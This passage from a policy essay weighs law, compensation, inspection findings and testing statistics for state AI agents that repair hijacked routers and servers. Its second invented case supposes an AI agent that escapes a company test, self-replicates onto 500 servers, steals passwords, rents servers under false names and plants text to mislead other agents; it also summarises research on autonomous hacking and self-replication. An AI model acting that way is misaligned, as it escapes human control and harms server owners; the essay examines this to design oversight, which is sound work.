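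Three other limits matter here:

- The Act excludes claims about law enforcement officers' "detention" of property, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that this can cover damage to goods while officers hold them. Government lawyers might try this argument, since the FBI calls its repairs seizures, although the router never leaves the owner's shelf.
- It excludes injuries suffered abroad, so the owner of a broken server in Poland could not use it.
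- It does not cover contractors' mistakes. An owner would have to sue a company hired under the August 2026 memorandum, which might claim protection because it was following the government's orders.

The Constitution also requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, but courts have mostly refused to apply this to damage caused by police. In *AmeriSource v. United States* (2008), the government seized an innocent company's medicines as evidence and kept them until they expired. The appeals court that hears such claims against the federal government held that this was not a taking for public use.

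In *Baker v. City of McKinney* (2023), another appeals court denied compensation to a Texas woman whose house police had wrecked while pursuing a fugitive. It ruled on the narrower ground that the damage was necessary to prevent imminent harm during an active emergency. Few botnet clean-ups would meet that test, but a claim against the FBI would be subject to the broader *AmeriSource* rule.

### British and continental European claims

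In Britain, an owner can sue the police or the government for negligence. The UK Supreme Court held in 2018 that police owed a duty of care to an elderly passer-by whom officers had knocked over while arresting a suspected drug dealer. The owner of a broken server might have a similar claim, but English courts are more reluctant to compensate purely financial losses, such as a week's missed bookings.

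Someone who suspects official hacking can also complain for free to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which can award compensation, but few owners would have reason to suspect it. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner must tell a person about an official error only if it caused significant harm or prejudice and telling them is in the public interest. In 2024, no error under any of the powers he oversees met that test.

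Continental European law more readily compensates people when nobody was careless. In France, a bystander harmed by a police operation can claim without proving fault if the harm is abnormal and special. "Special" means that the harm falls on particular people rather than the public at large, so owners might find it harder to claim for an error that broke thousands of routers than for one that broke a single server.

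German police law compensates uninvolved people whom a police measure harms. However, it generally treats the owner of a dangerous thing as responsible for the danger, even if the owner is innocent, and a hijacked server is such a thing. But in 2013 the Federal Court of Justice held that a landlord could in principle claim for damage that police did while searching a tenant's flat, unless he had known about the tenant's crimes. A hosting company whose customer turns out to be an attacker is in a similar position to the landlord.

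If European police buy an agent from a company, a household may also have a claim against that company. New EU product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They let a person claim for damage from a defective product without proving negligence, and that damage can include lost data, such as family photos. The rules don't cover data used for work, so a bakery that lost its orders would have to claim under other law.

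### When nobody was careless

Suppose an agency tests its agent on 3,000 machines, releases it in stages and follows every rule. The agent then restarts a clinic's server, and a disk that was already failing does not start again. Perhaps nobody was negligent, in which case the clinic pays for the damage.

American law makes this worse for the clinic. In a 1972 case about damage from a military aircraft's sonic boom, the Supreme Court held that the Federal Tort Claims Act does not allow liability without fault. An AI agent is also not an employee, so the clinic would have to find a person who had carelessly chosen, tested, instructed or supervised it, and the evidence would be in the agency's logs.

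In this example, the public should pay for the failures even if the agency was not at fault, although requiring fault would reward careful agencies and protect public money. The agency could foresee that some machines would fail, though not which ones. It accepted that risk to protect other people, without asking the clinic, and the public benefited.

A no-fault fund would compensate owners for damage. The United States has run one for vaccine injuries since the 1980s, partly because vaccination also protects people other than the patient. A small tax on each dose finances it. For router repairs, the cost would be small. If 1 percent of 10,000 repairs broke a router that cost $150 to replace, the fund would owe $15,000.

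Some people would claim for routers that had failed for other reasons. If old routers last another three years on average, about 64 of the 10,000 will fail in a given week. Paying for those would add less than $10,000, which is probably cheaper than investigating the claims.

Servers are different because false claims would be worth investigating. If an agent damaged 100 small businesses' servers and each business lost $20,000, the bill would be $2 million. If a fault appears within, say, a week of the repair, the agency should have to show from its logs that it did not cause the fault. The agency should pay from its own budget, because a separate fund would let it damage computers at somebody else's expense. A large expected bill is also useful information for whoever approves the operation.

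### What inspectors have found

Owners can rarely check what officials did, so they depend heavily on inspectors. The latest figures from three countries that audit official hacking mostly cover searches for evidence, because inspectors have had few repairs to examine.

| Country and period | Use of hacking powers | What inspectors reported |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2024 | 3,028 targeted equipment interference warrants, 565 of them urgent; commissioners refused 8 more | 9 errors, none serious enough to tell the person |
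| Australia, July to December 2025 | 42 computer access warrants and 1 data disruption warrant | No new formal recommendations; police still slow to destroy data |
| Netherlands, 2024 to early 2025 | The inspectors' letter gives no total | 1 entry into the wrong computer; weak incident records |

For Britain, IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2024* records nine errors for about 3,000 warrants, down from 25 errors the year before. That is a low rate, but authorities reported most of their errors themselves, so the count depends on their noticing and admitting them. An "error" also means a breach of the rules, so the figures may not include cases where officers follow the rules and still crash a server.

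IPCO also reports that linking an internet address to the right person or property remains the biggest risk for serious errors. In 2024, police went to the wrong addresses because of administrative mistakes while trying to help people in crisis. A state that used internet addresses to identify devices for repair would run the same risk many thousands of times.

The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Verslag toezicht wettelijke hackbevoegdheid politie 2024* (2025) reports that in 2024 the Dutch police hacking team entered a computer that its order did not cover. The team noticed quickly, took corrective steps and told the inspectors. It usually discovers incidents because somebody is paying attention, and has made little use of its logs to find them. It records incidents case by case, with no central register. Its mostly technical staff did not fully understand the legal rules and had no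 handbook that explained them.

The Dutch inspectors have moved from checking individual cases to checking the team's own quality system, and they looked at no individual cases for their report. The quality system was still unfinished, and they warned that for a time there might be little internal control and no outside supervision of individual cases. The change seems premature, because inspectors should keep checking cases until the quality system works.

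Dutch police have also found it hard to use only approved tools. In the *Brief van de Minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), the justice minister wrote that police usually rely on commercial hacking tools because no others are available. He plans to drop the rule that police may normally use only tools approved in advance. Every tool would still go to the inspection service, but if one fell short, a prosecutor could decide what extra checks to make. That may be enough when police are collecting evidence, because a court can later exclude it, but no later check can undo the damage if a repair wipes a server. Police using an agent built on a company's AI model would likewise depend on a product they can't fully examine.

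Australia's record has improved, but its Ombudsman, Anderson (2025), still found problems in *Surveillance powers under the microscope*. The Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission lacked records clearly showing that it had used its powers lawfully, though he found no evidence of unlawful use. The federal police had let one tracking device collect data for 22 days after the warrant expired. Inspectors had also found delays in destroying data during 14 inspections since 2015.

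Six months later, Anderson (2026) made no new recommendations in *Through the Surveillance Lens* and praised the commission's reforms. He wrote that agencies had generally used the powers less. That was true of surveillance devices, but the number of computer access warrants used rose from 15 to 42. The two reports also give different totals for the recommendations he made in early 2025, 13 in the first and 11 in the second.

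Australia's security law monitor (INSLM) was much more critical of who approves the warrants. INSLM's *Cyber-power safeguards not fit for purpose* reports that tribunal members had issued every warrant the monitor examined, including those for data disruption. He wanted retired judges to issue them, with independent technical advice and a public interest monitor taking part. The public interest monitor could speak for an owner who doesn't know about the application. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the powers beyond September while it considered his proposals.

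These findings suggest that people running hacking operations have often failed to follow their own record-keeping rules. Most of the failures were late, missing or scattered records, and outside inspection helped to correct several of them. But a missing record can also hide a worse failure, and inspectors can't tell when it does.

### What automatic logs would fix

If every command passed through a gateway, several of these failures would be unlikely. Nobody could collect data by mistake for 22 days after a warrant expired, and the gateway would fill in the register of warrants and devices as the work went on. It could also alert the inspectors within seconds if the agent requested a device not in the order.

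The Australian commission had trouble showing why it had needed the powers, and logs would not fix that, because even a perfect record of an agent's 400 commands does not show that entry was necessary. If the target list wrongly linked an internet address to a clinic, the log would show what looked like a correct repair, even though the agent had repaired the wrong machine. More logging also creates more data to protect and eventually destroy, and the Australian police already struggle to destroy data on time.

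Somebody also has to read the logs and report them honestly. In July 2026, IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) announced findings of serious and systemic failures by MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, in a case where two courts had received false evidence. (Agent X was a person, not an AI system.) The gateway should therefore send its records straight to the oversight body, so that the agency cannot choose which ones to pass on. IPCO has made a sensible start by asking about AI in its inspections, including AI features inside ordinary software.

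### What the public should see

The number of warrants is a poor measure of a clean-up, because a single warrant can cover thousands of computers. The agency should publish how many devices it entered, how many it entered by mistake, how many stopped working, how many owners confirmed receiving notice and how much it paid in compensation. Publishing these totals would not give attackers any useful information.

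The agency should also report whether the operation worked. The Dutch minister disclosed that 40 percent of uses of the hacking power produced nothing relevant, which lets parliament ask whether the results justify the intrusion. For a repair, the agency should report the share of devices still clean three months later, compared with similar devices that officials left alone.

The statute needs to set deadlines for these reports. In Australia, an account takeover warrant lets police take control of a suspect's online account. The federal police's internal rules require investigators to report on each warrant's effectiveness within 14 days of its end. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Account Takeover Warrants Annual Report 2024-25* found that three reports were late and could only suggest that the police remind their staff. A stronger rule would bar an agency from starting another operation until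 it had reported on the last one.

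## Two worked applications

Officials who want to enter private computers have to decide questions of necessity, legal authority and reliability together, usually quickly. The two cases below are invented, as are any figures without a named source.

### An invented case: 40,000 infected routers

Suppose criminals have infected 40,000 home routers across the United States and are using them to flood hospitals' booking systems with traffic. Twenty common models account for 36,000 of the routers, an average of 1,800 each, and another 40 models account for about 100 each. Restarting a router doesn't remove the malware. Internet providers have warned the owners and quarantined as many routers as they can, but they can't tell the attackers' commands from ordinary encrypted traffic. Entry is therefore necessary. The botnet warrants are available because the criminals broke into the routers and the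 routers are spread over more than five court districts.

Engineers need two days to write and test a removal command for one model. The common models would take 40 working days, and the rare ones, which account for a tenth of the routers, would take another 80. An AI agent could draft all 60 commands in an afternoon. It could also write a new command for each router as it went along, to deal with software versions nobody had foreseen.

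The rule for clean tests (3 divided by their number) applies to either method, and a short calculation shows where it comes from. If a repair breaks a share *p* of routers, the chance that *n* independent tests all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent limit is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large

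| Clean tests | Highest plausible failure rate | Broken routers out of 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 400 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 40 |
| 12,000 | 0.025% | 10 |

After 300 tests without a failure, as many as 400 routers could still break, though the actual number may be lower. Fixing 400 routers at $150 each would cost only $60,000, but some of those households would lose their phone line or a medical alarm along with the internet, and nobody asked them. An agency that will accept no more than ten broken routers needs about 12,000 tests without a failure.

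Resetting the same 300 routers and testing each one 40 times would not be enough. A fixed command does much the same thing on every run, so repeating it would add almost nothing. Repeated runs of an agent would show how consistent it is, but not how it copes with settings the laboratory never tried.

### Why routers of one model fail together

Routers of the same model have the same chips and built-in software, so a command that fills one router's memory and stops it from starting will probably do the same to the rest.

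Suppose the laboratory's 300 routers are 15 from each of the 20 common models. If all routers of a given model either survive the repair or fail together, the laboratory has 20 independent results rather than 300, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 1 percent to about 14 percent of models. If an agent improvises on the 40 models that the laboratory doesn't own, five or six of them could fail, disabling more than 500 routers. Even this estimate assumes that rare models behave like common ones.

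A fixed command avoids the problem if officials send it only to router models on which they have tested it. Some risk remains within each model. Fifteen tests without a failure show that the command doesn't break every router, but it could still break up to 18 percent of them, such as those with parental controls switched on. If there are 1,800 routers of that model, up to about 325 could break.

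Staged release works best against faults shared by every router of a model. If officials start with ten routers of each model, a command that disables the whole model cuts off ten households instead of 1,800. If a fault affects only one router in a hundred, the first ten would have less than a 10 percent chance of including an affected router. A second batch of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one, and would include about three on average. Stopping there would keep about 15 other households from losing their connection. But officials could mistake three broken routers for ones that owners had unplugged, so they should ask the providers' help desks to report complaints by model.

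### Deciding the router case

A judge should approve the operation if the agent only drafts the commands. Engineers would run each draft on real routers of that model, correct it and then freeze it. The FBI would then send fixed commands, which the warrant can set out in full. The agent would save most of the time spent writing the commands, but testing them would take just as long.

The approval should cover only tested router models. Each model should have its own staged release, and owners should be able to reverse the changes. The agency can buy a few second-hand routers to test rare models. If it can't find any of a particular model, it should leave that model to the providers, which at worst leaves a tenth of the botnet in place.

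The judge could also let the agent choose commands from that list. The agent would identify each infected router's model and software version, send the matching command, and leave the router alone if nothing matched. It should not edit a command during the operation, because the edited version would not have passed testing.

The judge should refuse to let the agent choose its own targets and methods. That discretion would gain the state very little, since the state can already identify infected routers by their responses to the botnet's own commands.

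If the providers found a way to block the attackers' orders, entry would no longer be necessary and the judge should refuse the whole application. The ban on improvised commands could be relaxed, but only after thousands of repairs without problems on a similar mix of models, all done with the owners' consent.

### An invented case: an AI agent that nobody directs

Suppose an AI agent has escaped from a company's test and copied itself onto 500 American servers. It hijacked 380 of them, which run small firms' websites in 14 court districts. It rents another 110 from hosting companies under false names, with money it earned online. An enthusiast runs the last ten and knows what the agent is. The agent steals passwords to reach more servers, and nobody gives it instructions.

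Nothing like this had happened by October 2026. AI agents had broken into systems and out of test environments, but *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) still classed full escape as hypothetical. *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported Anthropic's warning that self-replicating AI would come soon, but described the threat as less novel than it seemed.

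The technique already works in experiments. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents broke into vulnerable machines, stole login details and started a working copy of a language model there, which could then make further copies. The strongest model tested, Opus 4.6, succeeded in 81 percent of attempts, and much stronger models have appeared since.

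The smaller of the two models that copied themselves ran on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor that a small firm's web server rarely has. So the hijacked servers in the invented case probably hold only the program that sends requests, while the language model runs on rented machines. Officials should deal with the rented machines first, because the hijacked servers may then receive no more instructions.

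### Whether anyone has committed the offence

The botnet provision, Rule 41(b)(6)(B), applies only "in an investigation of a violation" of section 1030(a)(5) (Open Casebook, *Government Hacking*). Two of that section's three offences cover reckless or accidental damage, but they still require that somebody intentionally accessed the computer. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* concludes that a defendant must have had that intent, and that there was no defendant after the July 2026 attack.

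In August 2026, a federal appeals court considered a related question in a case about an AI assistant that shops on Amazon for its users. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote that the law punishes "whoever" enters a computer, and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person". On those facts, the user was the one who had entered Amazon's computers. The ruling is deliberately narrow and leaves open whether a company could control an agent closely enough to be responsible for the entry. But if only a person can commit the offence, an agent with no user cannot commit it alone.

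Lawyers disagree about whether the developer could be guilty. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, says in Tucker's *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) that it would be hard to attribute an agent's intentions to the company. Leonard Bailey, who once headed the department's cybersecurity unit, would not bring such a charge under current law. The attorney Elimu Kajunju disagrees in Johnson's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026), arguing that after several incidents companies can no longer say they didn't know.

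Kajunju is right about what companies know, but knowing that an agent might break in is closer to recklessness than to intent. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) describes a doctrine that might close this gap, wilful blindness, under which courts treat people as knowing what they deliberately avoided finding out. It could apply to a company that ignored repeated warnings about its agent, but it wouldn't apply to one whose well-guarded test failed in a new way.

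A warrant requires much less proof than a conviction, however. On the first day, officials wouldn't know that nobody directs the agent, and a criminal may well have released it. A magistrate judge in Washington considered a neighbouring provision of Rule 41 in *In re Search of One Apple iPhone Smartphone*. That provision lets judges authorise searches outside their district in terrorism investigations. The government needed only "reason to believe" that its conditions applied, but the judge checked whether the facts fitted the definition of terrorism rather than simply accepting the FBI's word.

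If courts read the botnet provision the same way, it probably applies until investigators rule out any real possibility that a person meant the agent to break in. The FBI's case for a warrant would therefore weaken as it found evidence against that intent, even though the servers would be just as infected. The FBI's theory of repair would fail once intent was ruled out, because a server can't be property used in a crime if there was no crime.

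The bills Congress is considering were written with companies in mind. One from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack, according to 葉's *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (2026). If Congress put that offence in section 1030(a)(5), the offence could support a botnet warrant only if the developer had been careless. The AI Kill Switch Act, described in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action* (2026), would let the government order large AI companies to shut down their models, but such an order would not stop a copy on a florist's web server.

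It would be simpler if the power to remove harmful software did not depend on a crime. Congress could let a judge authorise its removal from computers it entered without permission, whether or not a person intended the entry.

### Hijacked, rented and offered servers

For the 380 hijacked servers, officials should first seek consent to the removal from the owners and their hosting companies. If too few answer, a judge should grant a botnet warrant as long as the facts point to a possible human culprit. The application must include any evidence that there isn't one. If there is proof that the escape was an accident, the judge should refuse the warrant, and officials would have to rely on consent until Congress acted.

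A fixed command may not work here, since each copy of the escaped agent can hide in a different way. The state could use its own agent to find the copies, but that agent should see only file fingerprints and the names of running programs, in case the escaped agent has left text meant to mislead it. The state's agent could block a copy's connections without approval, but an official would have to approve every deletion.

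The botnet provision doesn't cover the 110 rented servers because nobody broke into them, so they are not "damaged without authorization". The state also has no need to enter the servers, because a hosting company can suspend an account opened under a false name and save a copy of the disk as evidence. Officials should ask it to do both, and get an ordinary warrant for the evidence. They should consider entry only if a company refuses to suspend the account, and only after seeking an order against the company.

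The enthusiast's ten servers aren't damaged either, but this case involves a person whose state of mind matters. Running a copy of an AI model is not in itself a crime. If officials show the enthusiast that the copies are breaking into other people's computers, and he keeps them running to help with the break-ins, he may be guilty of aiding them. That theory has a gap because the agent can't legally commit the offence he would be aiding. Prosecutors would have a stronger case with evidence that he gave the agent goals or passwords, because he would then be its user. With such evidence, a judge in his district could issue an ordinary warrant and officers could collect the machines. Officials should leave his copies alone if they attack nobody.

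### Acting before a judge has answered

Japan lets officials act first and report afterwards when there is no time to get approval. Whether an escaped agent justifies acting first depends on how fast it spreads compared with how long a judge takes to rule. The FBI can apply for a warrant by telephone, so I assume a ruling takes an hour.

If the number of copies doubles every day, waiting an hour for a judge turns 500 copies into about 515, too small an increase to justify acting without one. If it doubles every hour, the wait turns 500 into 1,000. Suppose officials can remove ten copies a minute, or 600 an hour. With hourly doubling, 500 copies produce about 350 new ones an hour, so officials could reduce the total. But 1,000 copies produce nearly 700 an hour, so the total would keep growing despite the removals.

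Seeking court approval after acting is therefore defensible only when waiting for it could put the agent out of reach. American courts let police act without a warrant in an emergency, but applying that rule to hundreds of strangers' servers would be new, so Congress should set the terms. Until a judge has ruled, officials should block only the agent copies' own connections, which leaves the websites running and is easy to undo. They should apply to the court at once and lift the blocks if it hasn't approved them within a day.

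A court could check a good deal in that day. As the iPhone ruling explains, a magistrate judge doesn't investigate the facts personally and can generally rely on an agent's sworn account, but must weigh the legal conclusions. The gateway's logs would add evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's word. A technical adviser could check every server entered against the target list and every command against the permitted ones. The adviser could also pick 60 of the 380 hijacked servers at random and examine the evidence that each contained the agent. If all 60 did, then by the 3/*n* rule, officials probably entered no more than about 5 percent, or 19 servers, by mistake. A few phone calls would show whether the owners' websites still worked.

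The court could not establish in a day whether a person was behind the agent, or whether another copy existed in someone's backups. It should therefore approve the blocks for a week at most, and require the FBI to report what it has learned about the agent's origin before anyone deletes a file.
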